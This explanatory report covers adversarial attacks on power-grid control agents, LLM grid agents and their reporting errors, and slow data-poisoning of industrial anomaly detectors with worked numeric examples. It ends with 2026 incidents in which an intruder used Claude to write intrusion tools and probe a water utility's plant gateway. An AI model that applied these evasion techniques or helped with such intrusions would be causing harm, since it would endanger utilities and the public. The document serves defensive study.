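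They built three perturbation agents. The first added random errors, as faulty sensors might. The second, the gradient-based attacker from the hundred-input example, shifted every reading slightly in the harmful direction. The third was trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward rose when the grid agent did badly, so over many simulated runs it could learn which false readings did the most damage, and when.

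The study measures robustness by how much reward the agent loses, how often it changes its decision, and how long the grid runs before it fails. Write *r* for the reward at each step with true readings and *r̃* for the reward with disturbed ones. The share of reward lost is then

$$\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\tilde r_t)}{\sum_t r_t}$$

None of these measures is enough alone. A changed decision may do no harm, since two different switches can relieve the same line equally well. An agent can also lose little reward for hours and then cause a blackout.

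To measure resilience, the study looks at how far the reward drops after a disturbance begins, how long it takes to recover, and the area between the normal and disturbed reward curves, which is the sum of *r* − *r̃* over the episode. Suppose the normal reward is 100 per five-minute step. One agent falls to 60 for four steps, rises to 80 for two and then recovers. Its drop is 40, its recovery takes 30 minutes, and the area is 4 × 40 + 2 × 20 = 200. Another agent falls only to 90 but stays there for 20 steps. The area is again 200, but the drop is 10 and the recovery takes 100 minutes. An operator with lines close to their limits would prefer the second agent, because a deep drop is more likely to end in a blackout.

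Under random faults and under the gradient-based attacker, the agent's performance mostly stayed above 90%. Under the learned attacker it fell below 30%.

The weak result of the gradient-based attacker is surprising, because coordinated errors normally do far more harm than random ones. One likely reason is that the agent picks from a list of possible switches, so a shift in its internal scores has no effect until a different switch ranks first. Another is that the gradient-based attacker works on one moment at a time, whereas the learned attacker is rewarded for what happens over the whole run and can prepare a failure several steps ahead. The learned attacker may not need to provoke a bad switch. Agents in these competitions usually do nothing until a line is close to its limit, so readings that make a full line look half empty could keep the agent idle, and an idle agent soon fails on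 this grid.

### What a noise test would have certified

A laboratory that tested this agent only with random faults would probably have approved it, no matter how many tests it ran. A thousand independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for random faults.

Adding the gradient-based attacker to the test would have made the approval look better supported without making it any safer. Any attack a tester tries gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a better attack may exist. Tjhay and colleagues can therefore promise at most 30% against an attacker with the same access, and a more patient or better-designed attacker might push the agent lower. A useful certificate would state which readings the attacker could change and by how much, and how the attacker was trained and for how long.

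Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but does not prescribe a test of this kind. The EU research project AI4REALNET, which funded the study, has since developed a broader test. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the test has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and uses perturbation agents that imitate cyberattacks and failures in each field, including power grids and railways. It also measures operators' workload and trust, which a simulation without people cannot do.

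### What a small simulated grid leaves out

The experiment covers only one agent on one grid, and the agent was not strong. The curriculum agent that Zetto and colleagues trained failed about halfway through the average scenario even with correct readings. An agent that looks several moves ahead might resist false readings better, or it might base its plans on them. Zetto and colleagues found that an agent given only the line loads performed as well as one given every available reading. Such an agent would leave an attacker fewer readings to falsify, but the study did not include attacks on it.

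The size of the grid could bias the result in either direction. With 20 lines, there are few alternative routes, so one bad switch may collapse the test grid when a national grid would survive it. But real transmission networks have thousands of nodes, and so far more layouts in which an agent can go wrong. Grid2Op also includes test grids with 36 and 118 substations, and the largest has planned maintenance, storage and an opponent that imitates attacks, according to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026).

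Real equipment also differs from its description in the data. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a trial with German transmission operators that used a conventional optimisation program instead of a learned agent. The program found a mathematically feasible layout for every hour of 71 past days and reduced simulated redispatch by about 7%. But some branches in the data could not be switched, and some components did not exactly match the real ones, so a person still had to check each proposal. Planners at two European grid operators are testing another such program, described in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*.

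That human check is the biggest difference between the simulation and a control room. In Grid2Op, the agent's choice takes effect at once, while a control-room assistant would propose a switching action that an operator could refuse. The check offers little protection if the operator's screens show the same false line loads that the assistant receives.

The learned attacker had to be trained against the agent over many runs, which nobody can do on a working grid without being noticed. A real attacker would need a simulator, a copy of the agent or a similar agent, and the ability to alter readings for hours.

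Finally, a Grid2Op run stops at a blackout, so the study cannot measure how operators would restore power afterward, which is a large part of what utilities mean by resilience. It can measure how an agent recovers from a disruption while the grid is still running.

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to let the agent practise against an attacker, which is called adversarial training. In its full form, the agent's settings θ and the attacker's settings θ′ are trained against each other:

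$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\theta'}\,J(\theta,\theta')$$

*J* is the agent's expected total reward. The attacker tries to minimize it, and the agent tries to maximize that minimum.

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applied this to agents that had done well in the 2020 competitions. The attacker cut power lines instead of falsifying readings. It could cut one line every 50 steps (roughly four hours) and could target only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout whatever the agent did.

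On a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, a learned attacker usually caused a blackout by cutting a single line. An attacker trained against one of the winners also shortened the average run of a different team's agent from about 38 hours to 8, so keeping an agent's code secret would offer limited protection. The agent it was trained against ran longer without attacks, averaging 66 hours, but lasted only an hour and a half under the same attacker. Pan and colleagues suggest the other team's agent may have been sturdier because it chose between the proposals of two agents.

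They then trained the winning agent further against different attackers. The table shows the average number of hours, out of 72, that the agent kept the grid running.

| Attacker in the extra training | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no extra training) | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Random cuts | 62.2 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Random cuts, more often on busy lines | 64.7 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
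| Learned attacker | 72.0 | 25.7 | 27.8 |

Practising against the learned attacker helped the agent with every kind of attack, and it also did better when nobody attacked it. Extra training time alone does not explain this, since agents that practised against random cuts also had extra training but were not protected from the learned attacker.

The hardened agent still lost the grid after little more than a day on average. Pan and colleagues also trained and tested it against the same learned attacker, which stayed fixed during the training. A new attacker, trained against the hardened agent, might find other weak points. They left the full version, in which both sides keep learning, for later work.

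Random line cuts did far more damage here than random measurement errors did in the 2025 experiment. Losing a line removes capacity, whereas errors in many readings partly cancel out. A grid agent could therefore pass a test with noisy data and still perform badly when a storm takes out lines.

Later studies support the main finding. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained agents on a grid of only five substations, with and without an opponent that disconnected lines. Their best type of agent needed about 1.5 million training steps before it could reliably keep the grid running on a scenario kept out of the training, but only about 0.1 million when trained against the opponent. The agents earned less reward while training against the opponent, so choosing agents by their training scores would have meant picking the wrong ones.

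Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, studied false readings, so their work is closer to that of Tjhay and colleagues. Their agent was meant to keep voltages within 5% of normal on a simulated local network with 123 connection points. The attacker knew the agent's inner workings and altered the voltage readings, either in one large step or in 20 small ones, each chosen after the previous one. Over 50 simulated days, an agent without adversarial training let voltages go out of range 650 times with true readings, 3,000 times under the one-step attack and 5,437 times under the 20-step attack.

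An agent trained against the one-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. An agent trained against the stronger attack had none under either. Part of the gain may reflect a poor starting point, because the ordinary agent broke the limits hundreds of times even without an attack. Still, gradient-based attacks can clearly make a grid controller perform much worse, and the mild result on the 14-substation grid is not good evidence that other systems are safe.

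### Language-model agents

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to agents built on large language models. An engineer types a request, and the model chooses which engineering programs to run, reads their output and writes a report. Most designs leave the arithmetic to trusted software. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) also recommends a verification gate that checks each result against physical and operating limits before the operator sees it.

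Developers usually test these agents by comparing their work with a human's. In *AgentiGrid*, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to study faults on an artificial grid with 10,000 connection points. In some sessions it had to add a 100 MW load, about the size of a large data centre, and then simulate a short circuit at the same place. The researchers ran 120 sessions with four language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In every session the agent issued the right commands and matched the results people had obtained with the same software.

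The written reports were less reliable. In two sessions, the model GLM-5.3 mistook the lowest voltage anywhere on the grid for the voltage at the site of the new load, so the report put the voltage drop from the new load at 2.6% of the normal level, when it was 15.9%. Tsybina and colleagues point out that checking whether each number came from the software would miss this error, because every number was individually correct. A gate that checks voltages against the permitted range would also miss it, because all the voltages were within that range. Someone deciding whether to connect a data centre there could be badly misled.

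The task was also simple, and the prompts spelled out nearly every step. On longer work, agents are poor at finding their own mistakes. In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026), two agents ran a study on an artificial 2,000-point model of the Texas grid. The agents' checks caught two of the errors listed in the paper, and the human researchers caught six.

Some newer tests measure judgement as well as accuracy. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), an agent must find the most dangerous pairs of simultaneous failures on a grid with 39 connection points. It may check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs exactly before it names the worst 20, so it has to choose which pairs to check, as engineers do on grids too large to check in full.

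The closest equivalent to the random faults of Tjhay and colleagues is a test by Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*. Their agents restore power to a local network after a fault, by choosing which switches to operate. In 800 simulated cases, the agents received either clean information or reports that were sparse, noisy, old or likely to conflict. The score, called regret, compares the cost *C* of the agent's actions with the lowest cost found, *C*\*, and with the cost of doing nothing, *C*⁰:

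$$R = \frac{C - C^*}{C^0 - C^*}$$

Zero means that the agent matched the best known plan, and one means that it did no better than leaving people in the dark.

All five language models had a median regret of zero, so each matched the best plan in at least half its runs. But in the worst 5% of runs, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and between 0.87 and 1 for the others. Average regret rose for every model when the information was worse, from 0.065 to 0.158 for Llama 3.1. With noisy reports, the best language model averaged 0.089, compared with 0.060 for a simple rule that always takes the most useful next step and 0.054 for an idealised version of the utilities' usual automatic method. The models had between 3 and 24 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

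Subrahmanyam and Choudhary also put a safety guard between the agents and the switches. It rejected 15,706 proposed actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. No unsafe action got through, but the guard worked from the true state of the simulated network, which the agents could not see. A real guard would depend on measurements, so the noise or forged data that misled the agent could mislead the guard too.

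None of these tests included an attacker. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), found that security was among the least developed areas of research on power-system agents and that systematic security tests were largely missing. Language-model agents have weak points that a switching agent lacks. An attacker could hide instructions in a document that the agent retrieves, or get it to misuse a program it controls. The survey recommends giving each agent only the access it needs and requiring explicit authorisation for high-impact actions. It also notes that GAIA, an assistant for grid dispatchers, could give correct advice in rare emergencies but too late or without enough urgency. A test that scores only the final answer would count that advice as a success.

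Developers of these systems mostly present them as assistants. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), on agents for transmission operators' planning studies, calls for explicit human approval of critical actions and a log of what each agent did. The experiments for its proposed evaluation have not yet been run.

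## Attack detectors for industrial plants that are retrained as the plant changes

Safety guards and human operators depend on true measurements, so researchers have built neural networks that check the measurements. Such a detector learns how a plant's readings normally behave and raises an alarm when they deviate. Because the plant changes, engineers retrain the detector on recent data, and an attacker who can alter those data can change what the detector treats as normal.

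### Learning what normal looks like

Much of this research uses recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design runs for security experiments. The recordings contain 51 values per second from seven days of normal operation and four days when researchers carried out 36 attacks.

A common type of detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) takes 20 successive readings from each of four signals and compresses these 80 numbers to 53. It can still rebuild them fairly well because the readings depend on one another. For example, when an inlet valve opens, the flow increases and the water level rises. The network learns these relations by training on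 normal data. If someone forges a low water level while the flow meter shows water pouring in, the relations no longer hold and the rebuilt values don't match the input.

For each moment *t*, the detector compares every reading *x* with its rebuilt value *x̂* and keeps the largest gap, called the reconstruction error:

$$r_t = \max_i \,|\hat x_{t,i} - x_{t,i}|$$

It raises an alarm only if the error stays above a threshold τ throughout a short period of length *W*:

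$$\min_{t-W \le k \le t} r_k > \tau$$

Requiring several large errors in a row prevents false alarms from brief spikes. Suppose engineers scale the readings so that each sensor's normal range has a width of 1, and set the threshold at 0.2. Successive errors of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 cause an alarm, but errors of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.04 do not, because two of them are below the threshold.

### Why engineers retrain

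A detector's model of normal operation goes out of date as the seasons change, equipment wears and engineers alter the process. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a test on two sets of recordings made at different times in the same test plant. The plant had changed so much in between that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one. Retraining on the new data solved the problem.

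Detectors are usually retrained without anyone inspecting the data. The main precaution is to use only readings that raised no alarm, which keeps out sudden, obvious forgeries but lets in any reading that falls just short of triggering an alarm.

### Walking the limit upward

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector simple enough to work through by hand. It stores the average of past readings and raises an alarm when a new reading is too far from that average. They studied it for use on computer networks, but the arithmetic is the same for sensor readings from a water tank.

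Suppose a sensor reports the level of a tank once a minute, the level is normally 200 cm, and the detector allows a deviation of 10 cm. After each accepted reading *x*, it updates its average *c* with a memory of *n* = 100 readings:

$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{x - c}{n}$$

An attacker who controls the sensor wants to report 250 cm without triggering an alarm. The limit is 210 cm, so the attacker first reports 210 cm, which the detector accepts. The average rises by a hundredth of the difference between the reading and the old average, to 200.1 cm, and the limit rises to 210.1 cm. The attacker then reports 210.1 cm, and the process repeats. The last column of the table shows the same attack on a detector that starts with 100 readings and never discards any.

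| False readings so far | Alarm limit, memory of 100 readings | Alarm limit, nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210.0 cm | 210.0 cm |
| 1 | 210.1 cm | 210.1 cm |
| 100 | 220.0 cm | 216.9 cm |
| 200 | 230.0 cm | 221.0 cm |
| 400 | 250.0 cm | 226.1 cm |

With the short memory, the attack takes 400 readings, or less than seven hours. If the detector keeps every reading, each false one counts for less than the one before, and reaching 250 cm takes about 5,400 readings, or nearly four days. If the detector already had a year of readings in memory, the attack would take more than 50 years. Nelson and Joseph proved in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance when the detector keeps every reading. Kloft and Laskov later showed that it grows only in proportion to the distance when the memory is limited.

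A detector with a long memory, however, adapts slowly when the plant changes. Suppose engineers replace a pump and the level settles at 208 cm. With the short memory, the average covers nearly two thirds of the change within 100 readings. With a year of readings in memory, the average moves only 0.6 cm in a month. If a second change then raises the level to 216 cm, every reading sets off an alarm. Because the detector learns only from readings that raise no alarm, it will never catch up unless someone intervenes.

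The two risks are in fact tied to the same number. If the true level rises steadily by *v* cm per reading, the average trails behind it by *nv*. The readings stay inside the limit *r* as long as *nv* is no more than *r*, so the fastest real change that the detector can follow is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{r}{n}$$

which is 0.1 cm per reading in the example. The attacker also moves the limit by *r*/*n* per reading. Any setting that lets the detector follow real changes twice as fast also doubles the speed of the attack.

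Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker who controls only part of the data can make only limited progress. Suppose the tank has five sensors that report in turn, and one is false. Each false reading raises the average by 0.1 cm, and each of the four honest readings pulls it back by a hundredth of the distance it has moved. The average stops rising when it is 2.5 cm too high, so the limit never passes 212.5 cm, however long the attack lasts. With three false sensors out of five, the average would move so far that the honest readings would set off alarms, which should lead staff to stop the retraining. This protection requires sensors that an attacker cannot reach together. Kravchik and colleagues argue that spare sensors protect against faults rather than deliberate attacks, because they usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier.

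### From hard to poison to easy

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) was the first paper to test slow poisoning on autoencoders that detect attacks on industrial equipment. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it will retrain, but can falsify only the sensor signal, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. The false data must not raise an alarm, and the poisoned detector must stay quiet on normal data, since a burst of false alarms would reveal the attack.

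Kravchik and Shabtai took ten attacks from the SWaT recordings and looked for false training data that would hide each one from the detector. They found none for the attacks at their original size. Most of the forged readings were far outside the normal range, and in one attack the reading reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. When they shrank the attacks, four went undetected, though one of them needed no poisoning because its error was already below the detection threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the other. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

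The 2021 paper, which Kravchik and Shabtai wrote with Biggio, nearly reversed that conclusion. It used seven of the original ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. When the detector looked at two successive readings at a time, false data hid all seven attacks, and one to three batches were enough for most of them. When it looked at 30 readings, false data still hid six of the seven, but this took 5 to 39 batches.

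The difference is most likely due to attack size. The 2020 experiments used the recorded attacks, which had extreme values. In 2021 the researchers rebuilt the attacks by altering normal recordings, and no reading moved by more than the width of the normal range. They also changed how they scaled the data and trained the network, and did not test these changes separately. The 2021 result weakens the earlier recommendation to add sensors to the model. Each 2021 detector modelled three or four related signals and poisoning still worked, so adding sensors is not a reliable defence.

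An attacker would still need time, because in tests on artificial signals, hiding a large attack often took several times more false data than the detector's original training set contained. Kravchik and colleagues expect natural changes in the plant to undo some of the poisoning during a long attack, which a person may also notice.

Recorded data cannot show how a plant reacts to poisoned data, because a false level reading makes the controller open or close valves, which changes the other readings. In 2022 Kravchik and colleagues therefore attacked a simulated chemical plant with working controllers. The poisoned data could shut the plant down too early, so they had to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. Using these models, they hid four attacks that each ended in an emergency shutdown, with 4 to 11 batches of false data. Three raised no alarm,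 and the fourth raised alarms only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. Few attackers could prepare this way without a good simulator of the plant.

Their most encouraging result for defenders came from changing the detector. When they used poison designed for an autoencoder against a different type of neural network, it did not hide the attack in any of the 70 settings. The second network's reconstruction error still fell by about as much as the autoencoder's, so a longer attack might have succeeded.

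### Contaminated training data

All these experiments assumed that the detector screens its own training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody screens it. Engineers often assemble training data from archives and exported logs, where a missing label or an intruder can put attack readings among the normal ones. The researchers added recorded attack readings to the normal SWaT data, in amounts equal to 1 to 10% of the original, and trained 11 types of detector on the result.

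Each detector's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of attack readings it caught. A perfect score is 1. The table gives results for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | F1 with clean data | Attack readings missed with clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences (LSTM) | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its neighbours) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
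| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

The detectors that did best on clean data generally lost the most. For the sequence autoencoder, 1% of randomly chosen attack readings halved the score, from 0.88 to 0.44. Random noise added to normal readings did little harm. The score of PCA, which summarises the data by their main directions of variation, barely fell. PCA also took 1.5 seconds to train, compared with 140 seconds for the sequence autoencoder.

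Screening largely explains the contrast with Kravchik's experiments, where the attacker sometimes needed more poisoned data than there was training data. If false data must pass the existing detector, the attacker has to work in small steps. Without that check, the attacker can insert the finished attack. Screening is therefore still worth having, even though the attack in the tank example defeated it in seven hours.

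The design of the 2026 test may also overstate the harm from contamination in practice. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings into training and test sets at random for every detector except the sequence autoencoder, so an attack reading that they inserted as normal could come from one second before a reading in the test set. A nearest-neighbour detector would then find an almost identical reading in its training data and raise no alarm. A real attacker would have to plant data from an attack that had not yet happened, although someone who had rehearsed it on a similar plant might manage that.

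The good result for PCA is also limited, because the inserted readings were not designed to mislead any particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues mention earlier research that distorted PCA detectors with data designed to poison them. A utility could reasonably choose PCA to protect itself against careless record-keeping, but the 2026 results do not show that it would resist a skilled attacker.

The SWaT recordings cover only eleven days, which is too short to show seasonal changes or equipment wear. These experiments therefore measure the harm done by poisoning, but not how many false alarms retraining prevents.

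### Telling real drift from malicious drift

Engineers can run a separate program, a drift detector, to decide when a model needs retraining. Many detectors first issue a warning, which makes the system start collecting recent data, and then a stronger signal, which makes it replace the old model with one trained on those data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that existing detectors assume every drift is natural. An attacker could fake a drift to force retraining on false data, or interfere with the model's adaptation to a real one.

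Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, an older reference and the latest readings. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that such detectors miss some kinds of drift. For example, if both windows slide forward and each holds 100 readings, a pattern that repeats every 100 readings always puts the same mixture of values in both, so the detector misses it however large its swings. In simulations with 500 runs per setting, the detectors missed almost exactly the patterns that the theory predicted.

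The blind spot depends on the choice of reference. A reference window that keeps growing misses only readings that vary at the beginning and then stay constant at their average. No changing pattern can escape both designs, so running them together would in theory close the gap. Hinder and colleagues note that, in general, a change must escape every detector in a combination to go unnoticed. The blind spots they describe are also awkward to exploit, because the repeating pattern must be present from the beginning, as a later start would itself be a change.

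Water demand follows a weekly cycle, and engineers want alarms for leaks but not for the usual weekend changes in demand. Hinder and colleagues found that a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. But a detector that ignores a weekly cycle would also ignore a false weekly cycle that an attacker had established before monitoring began.

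A slow attacker can also exploit ordinary noise, which the proof leaves out. If each false reading is 0.01 cm higher than the last, the averages of two neighbouring windows of 100 readings always differ by 1 cm. A detector that ignores differences below 2 cm, because random variation could cause them, would never raise an alarm. If it instead compared new readings with a fixed window from before the attack, the difference would reach 2 cm after about 250 readings, but the detector would also raise an alarm for any real change of that size.

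Some researchers have tried to build drift detectors that resist manipulation. Korycki and Krawczyk train a network to reconstruct the current data and limit the influence of corrupted samples on its training. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) compares new data with old data both one sample at a time and as a group, since forged samples may look normal individually but not together. Both papers report good results against attacks. Kuppa and Le-Khac use an industrial control system as their motivating example, but they tested the method on computer-network data, so its performance on data from pumps and valves is unknown.

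These methods can catch careless forgeries, but not one that exactly imitates a genuine change in the plant. Suppose deposits building up on a sensor would raise its readings by 1 cm a week, and an attacker raises them by exactly the same amount. The detector receives identical numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer to both, and a better network or more training data would not help. If it adapts to the rise, it misses the attack, and if it does not, the ageing sensor sets off a false alarm.

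### Adapting or freezing

A detector that is retrained as its plant changes can learn to classify an attack as normal. Without retraining, it raises false alarms when the plant changes. Engineers can trade one risk against the other by adjusting how quickly the detector is retrained, but they cannot remove both this way.

Freezing a detector leaves several weaknesses. When the plant changes, a frozen detector raises false alarms until the staff ignore it or switch it off. Kloft and Laskov note that some attackers seek the same result by sending junk data to cause so many alarms that the operator gives up. Freezing also preserves any contamination in the original training data, such as the 1% in the 2026 study. And it does not stop an attacker who can forge the detector's inputs during the attack. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which such attackers concealed most of the SWaT attacks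 without poisoning any data.

The case for retraining is weaker for attack detectors than for the French demand forecasts. Forecasts can soon be checked against actual demand, so a bad update shows up as a larger error. A poisoned detector that misses an attack raises no alarm, just like a healthy detector when nothing is wrong. Attacks are rare, so years may pass before anyone learns that the detector has stopped working. Engineers could add test anomalies to a copy of the data and check that the detector still catches them, though the tests would have to include slow, subtle anomalies.

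Retraining frequency should therefore depend on how fast the plant changes. A treatment plant whose process stays the same for years gains little from weekly retraining, which gives an attacker 52 opportunities a year to poison the training data. If the plant's only regular change is seasonal, a model trained on a full year of checked data may need no updates.

For a perfect forgery, the attacker must also be able to falsify every reading the detector sees. The most useful defences add information from other sources, and the others limit how far or how fast an attacker can move.

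### Defences and their costs

Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the original detector, with a wider limit, running as a reference beside the one that adapts. In the tank example, a fixed limit of 225 cm would stop the attack after 150 readings, long before it reached 250 cm. Moving slowly would not help the attacker, because the reference does not adapt. However, a person must investigate and reset the reference whenever a legitimate change to the plant shifts the level by more than 25 cm. If staff routinely reset it without investigating, the attacker gains another 25 cm each time.

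Operators can also lower the adaptive detector's threshold. Kravchik and colleagues found that this made poisoning harder, and that a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.2 caused no false alarms in the SWaT data. Real plants probably vary more than the laboratory system did over the eleven days of that data, so they would need a higher threshold. Another option is to run two adaptive detectors that process sequences of different lengths and raise an alarm if either one detects an anomaly. On artificial signals, hiding a large attack took 8 batches of poisoned data against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against the pair.

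The plant can quarantine new readings for, say, 30 days before it trains the detector on them. This does not reveal a forgery, but it gives people a month to find a broken sensor or an intruder and delete the affected data. Engineers should also keep earlier versions of the model so they can return to one from before the intrusion. But the delay means the detector is always a month out of date. If the detector allows a deviation of 10 cm and the normal level drifts by 0.1 cm a day, the delay uses up 3 cm of that allowance.

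*Physical consistency checks.* Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise its level. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, so each centimetre of depth holds 100 litres. If an attack raises the reported level by 0.1 cm a minute, the readings imply 10 litres a minute that no flow meter has recorded. This mismatch is detectable if the meters' combined error is 3 litres a minute. An attack at a quarter of that speed would be hidden by the error, but would take 27 hours instead of seven. The check limits how fast an attacker can shift the reported level and a frozen reference limits how far, so using both leaves much less room for an attack than using either alone.

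An autoencoder also learns how flow and water level are related, but retraining on forged data can teach it a different relation. That may be why poisoning worked even on detectors that modelled several related signals. A conservation-of-water equation written into the monitoring software changes only when a person edits it, for example after adding a pipe to the tank. A check based on this equation fails if the attacker can also forge the flow readings to match the forged level.

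*Human sign-off.* An engineer can approve each new model before it replaces the current one, but this gives little protection if the engineer sees only the latest change. An attacker who raises the limit by 1 cm a day would need 40 approvals, and each step would look harmless. The engineer should see the total change since the last thoroughly checked model, along with examples of readings that the checked model rejected and the new one accepts.

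Real changes to a plant often have a known cause, such as a new pump or a different chemical dose. If retraining has moved the limit for a tank's water level by 15 cm and the maintenance records show no work on the tank, the engineer has a reason to refuse the new limit. Gradual wear leaves no such record, so the engineer would need an independent measurement, such as someone measuring the water level by hand.

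## AI-assisted attacks on water utilities and industrial controllers in 2026

The attackers in the best-documented infrastructure cases of 2026 targeted ordinary computers and controllers, and in two of the three cases below they used AI to do it. These attacks did not require the patience or the good knowledge of a plant's own AI needed to poison an attack detector.

### A water utility in Monterrey

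In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office IT of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico. The same intruder attacked several Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos, an OT security company, to study those related to the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

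The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and report on it in Spanish. One 17,000-line script combined 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude reworked the tools whenever something failed. A program for controlling the compromised machines went from basic to professional quality in two days.

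Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to attack water equipment. The intruder told Claude to gather information across the office network. While doing so, Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office and offers a web page for monitoring and control. It identified the server as a route towards the plant and rated it a valuable target. It then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got any further into the OT.

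The intruder reached the office network and a login page but caused no physical effects. Dragos describes no AI in the utility's own operations, and the intrusion did not depend on any. Anyone inside the office network could open the login page, and only a single password protected it.

Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. Its main technical finding is more credible because it makes the threat seem less serious. Dragos concluded that the AI models mostly saved the intruder time and gave them no new capability specific to industrial systems. Claude found the plant gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network, which would normally take a person much longer.

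### Siemens controllers in the United States

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. According to the agencies, the attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet, especially those with outdated software, default passwords or no password. Their scripts pose as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change data on the controller. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

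The agencies named no victims and reported no physical damage. They judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The targets were ordinary PLCs, not AI systems. The agencies noted that some owners may not realise their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access. The agencies did not explain in the advisory how they knew that AI wrote the scripts.

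Attacks had already physically affected water systems that summer. Two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, according to Greig (2026) in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. Officials suspected Iranian hackers of targeting the utilities' PLCs. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. The agencies did not attribute the pressure changes to AI-generated scripts, but Sabin reports that the scripts target a type of device that played a key role in the attacks.

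Sabin also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at around the same time, without affecting the wider power supply. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. When Sabin wrote, the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were not public.

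### Refrigeration in French supermarkets

The attack with the most visible physical effects, on refrigeration in French supermarkets, has no confirmed link to AI. On the night of 11 October 2026, refrigerators and freezers began to heat up in an attack that affected about 700 stores. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that one store manager in Normandy found freezers at 40°C and a fan in the fish cold room at 70°C. He threw away €3,000 worth of fresh food. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into the lost food and into fires, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

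The attackers reached the central controllers that let contractors monitor refrigeration over the internet. Refrigeration units already warm up periodically to melt frost, so the attackers only had to change the settings to make these defrosting cycles longer. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, said most of the compromised ones were old models that no longer received security updates.

In August, the security company Claroty had shown that an attacker could switch off the cooling through one Danfoss controller while falsifying its temperature readings. A scan that month found 3,726 such controllers reachable from the public internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. The attackers do not seem to have falsified the readings at the Normandy store, because monitoring staff noticed the irregularities that same morning. If they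 had, the store might have sold some of the food before anyone noticed.

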